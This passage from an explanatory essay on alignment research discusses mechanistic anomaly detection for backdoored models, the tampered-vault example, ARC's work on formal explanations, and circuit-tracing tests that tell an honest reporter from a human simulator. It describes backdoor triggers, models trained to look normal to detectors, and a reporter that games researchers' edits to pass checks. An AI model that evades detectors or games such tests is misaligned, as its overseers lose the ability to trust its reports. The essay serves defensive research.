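3. Calculate how strongly the losses on the new input correlate with those on each trusted example.
4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

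Suppose four altered versions of a model have losses of 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on a trusted picture of an airplane. If their losses on a new picture are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8, the correlation with the trusted losses is 1, because the same changes harm both outputs. If their losses on another new picture are 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, the correlation is 0. The original model may call both new pictures airplanes, but it probably does so for a different reason on the second, such as a checkerboard pattern that an attacker trained it to recognise.

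The method averaged 0.93 on a standard rating of defences across seven kinds of planted trigger and four sets of images, compared with 0.83 for the next best. On language models, it scored at least 0.98 for distinguishing normal from triggered behaviour, where guessing scores 0.5. It still worked on models trained to make their activations look normal, on which methods based on activations failed.

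The paper's theoretical explanation is that a hidden mechanism has to rely on parameter changes that hardly affect normal behaviour, because otherwise ordinary tests would reveal it. This makes sense for a trigger an attacker adds to a model. It may apply less well to tampering in the vault, because a predictor could use the same parameters to forecast a real diamond and a picture of one on a screen. The two forecasts might then correlate strongly even though they have different causes.

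Results on language models that make systematic errors are also mixed. Mallen and colleagues' detector scored 0.95 on their quirky models. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tried many ways of describing and scoring a model's internal features. Some detectors did very well on particular tasks, but none worked for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the technique may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better ways to evaluate them.

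A high average score would not be enough to protect the vault. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 plans involve tampering, and a detector catches 98% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless plans. It flags 98 plans with tampering and about 2,000 harmless ones. The owner can reject every flagged plan and still have nearly 98,000 harmless ones to choose from. But two plans with tampering also remain, and a search for the best-looking picture may well choose one of them.

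### ARC's work on mechanistic explanations

To improve on this, researchers need a clearer definition of when two outputs have the same reason. Mark Xu of ARC and Filan discussed the problem in July 2023 and connected it to "Formalizing the Presumption of Independence", a paper about making informal mathematical reasoning precise. The presumption is that quantities are unrelated until someone finds a reason they are related.

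Suppose each of three sensors detects a diamond 90% of the time. If their readings were independent, all three would detect one 0.9³ = 73% of the time. If all three actually do so 90% of the time, something must explain their agreement. In trusted cases, they agree because they all respond to the same diamond. Now suppose the predictor forecasts that all three will detect a diamond under a new plan. If the usual explanation accounts for this forecast, the owner has some reason to trust the sensors. If the forecast instead depends on the plan taking over the computer that records the readings, the usual explanation no longer applies, and researchers could flag the plan without finding which of the predictor's variables represent "diamond" or "tampering".

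This approach would still fail if nobody could tell two explanations apart in a reasonable amount of time. For many years, nobody could quickly tell whether a number passed the Fermat test because it was prime or because it was a Carmichael number.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has continued in this direction, and in 2026 it described its current work as theoretical research on how to produce formal mechanistic explanations of neural network behaviour. *Returning to ARC*, a statement by its returning executive director, sets out a plan to find such explanations and then use them to detect and correct misalignment, which it calls an ambitious bet. The aim is now much broader than training a reporter, because a good explanation of a network's behaviour could reveal problems that nobody had thought to ask about.

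### What circuit tracing could show

Researchers use circuit tracing to try to follow how features inside a network influence each other and the output. In principle, they could use it to check whether a model answers "What will the camera show?" and "Is the diamond there?" with the same components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) explains why this was still difficult in early 2025. The usual methods for breaking activations into features show which features are active, but not which mechanisms are active, because the parameters implement the mechanisms. Anomaly detection requires knowing which mechanisms are active, although it may not require a full description of what each one does.

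Finding shared components would not settle the question, even with a perfect trace, because both reporters use the predictor's computation. In Christiano's example, they differ by less than one part in 100 million. Researchers would have to check whether, in the small part that differs, the answer depends on what happened to the camera or on what the owner would believe about it.

They could do this by editing one of these at a time. Suppose the predictor expects a working camera and a normal picture, and the question is whether the camera shows what is really in the room:

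| Edit | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Make tampering likely, but keep the picture normal | Changes to "no" | Still says "yes" |
| Make the picture look fake, but keep tampering unlikely | Still says "yes" | Changes to "no" |

Researchers can run this test without anyone knowing the truth about a real break-in, so it is one of the few that could work for facts nobody can check. But they have to find the predictor's representation of tampering and separate it from its representation of what looks like tampering. The two usually occur together in cases people can label, so researchers would need examples where they differ, such as thefts the owners discovered only later.

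ARC's prize results also include a counterexample to using such edits in training. A reporter could detect an edit to the predictor, infer from it what the researchers want the predictor to assume, and answer as a person who made that assumption would. It would pass both rows of the table and still be wrong about real tampering. Learning this would help a reporter only if its training included edits, so researchers would get better evidence by saving the edits for a final test.
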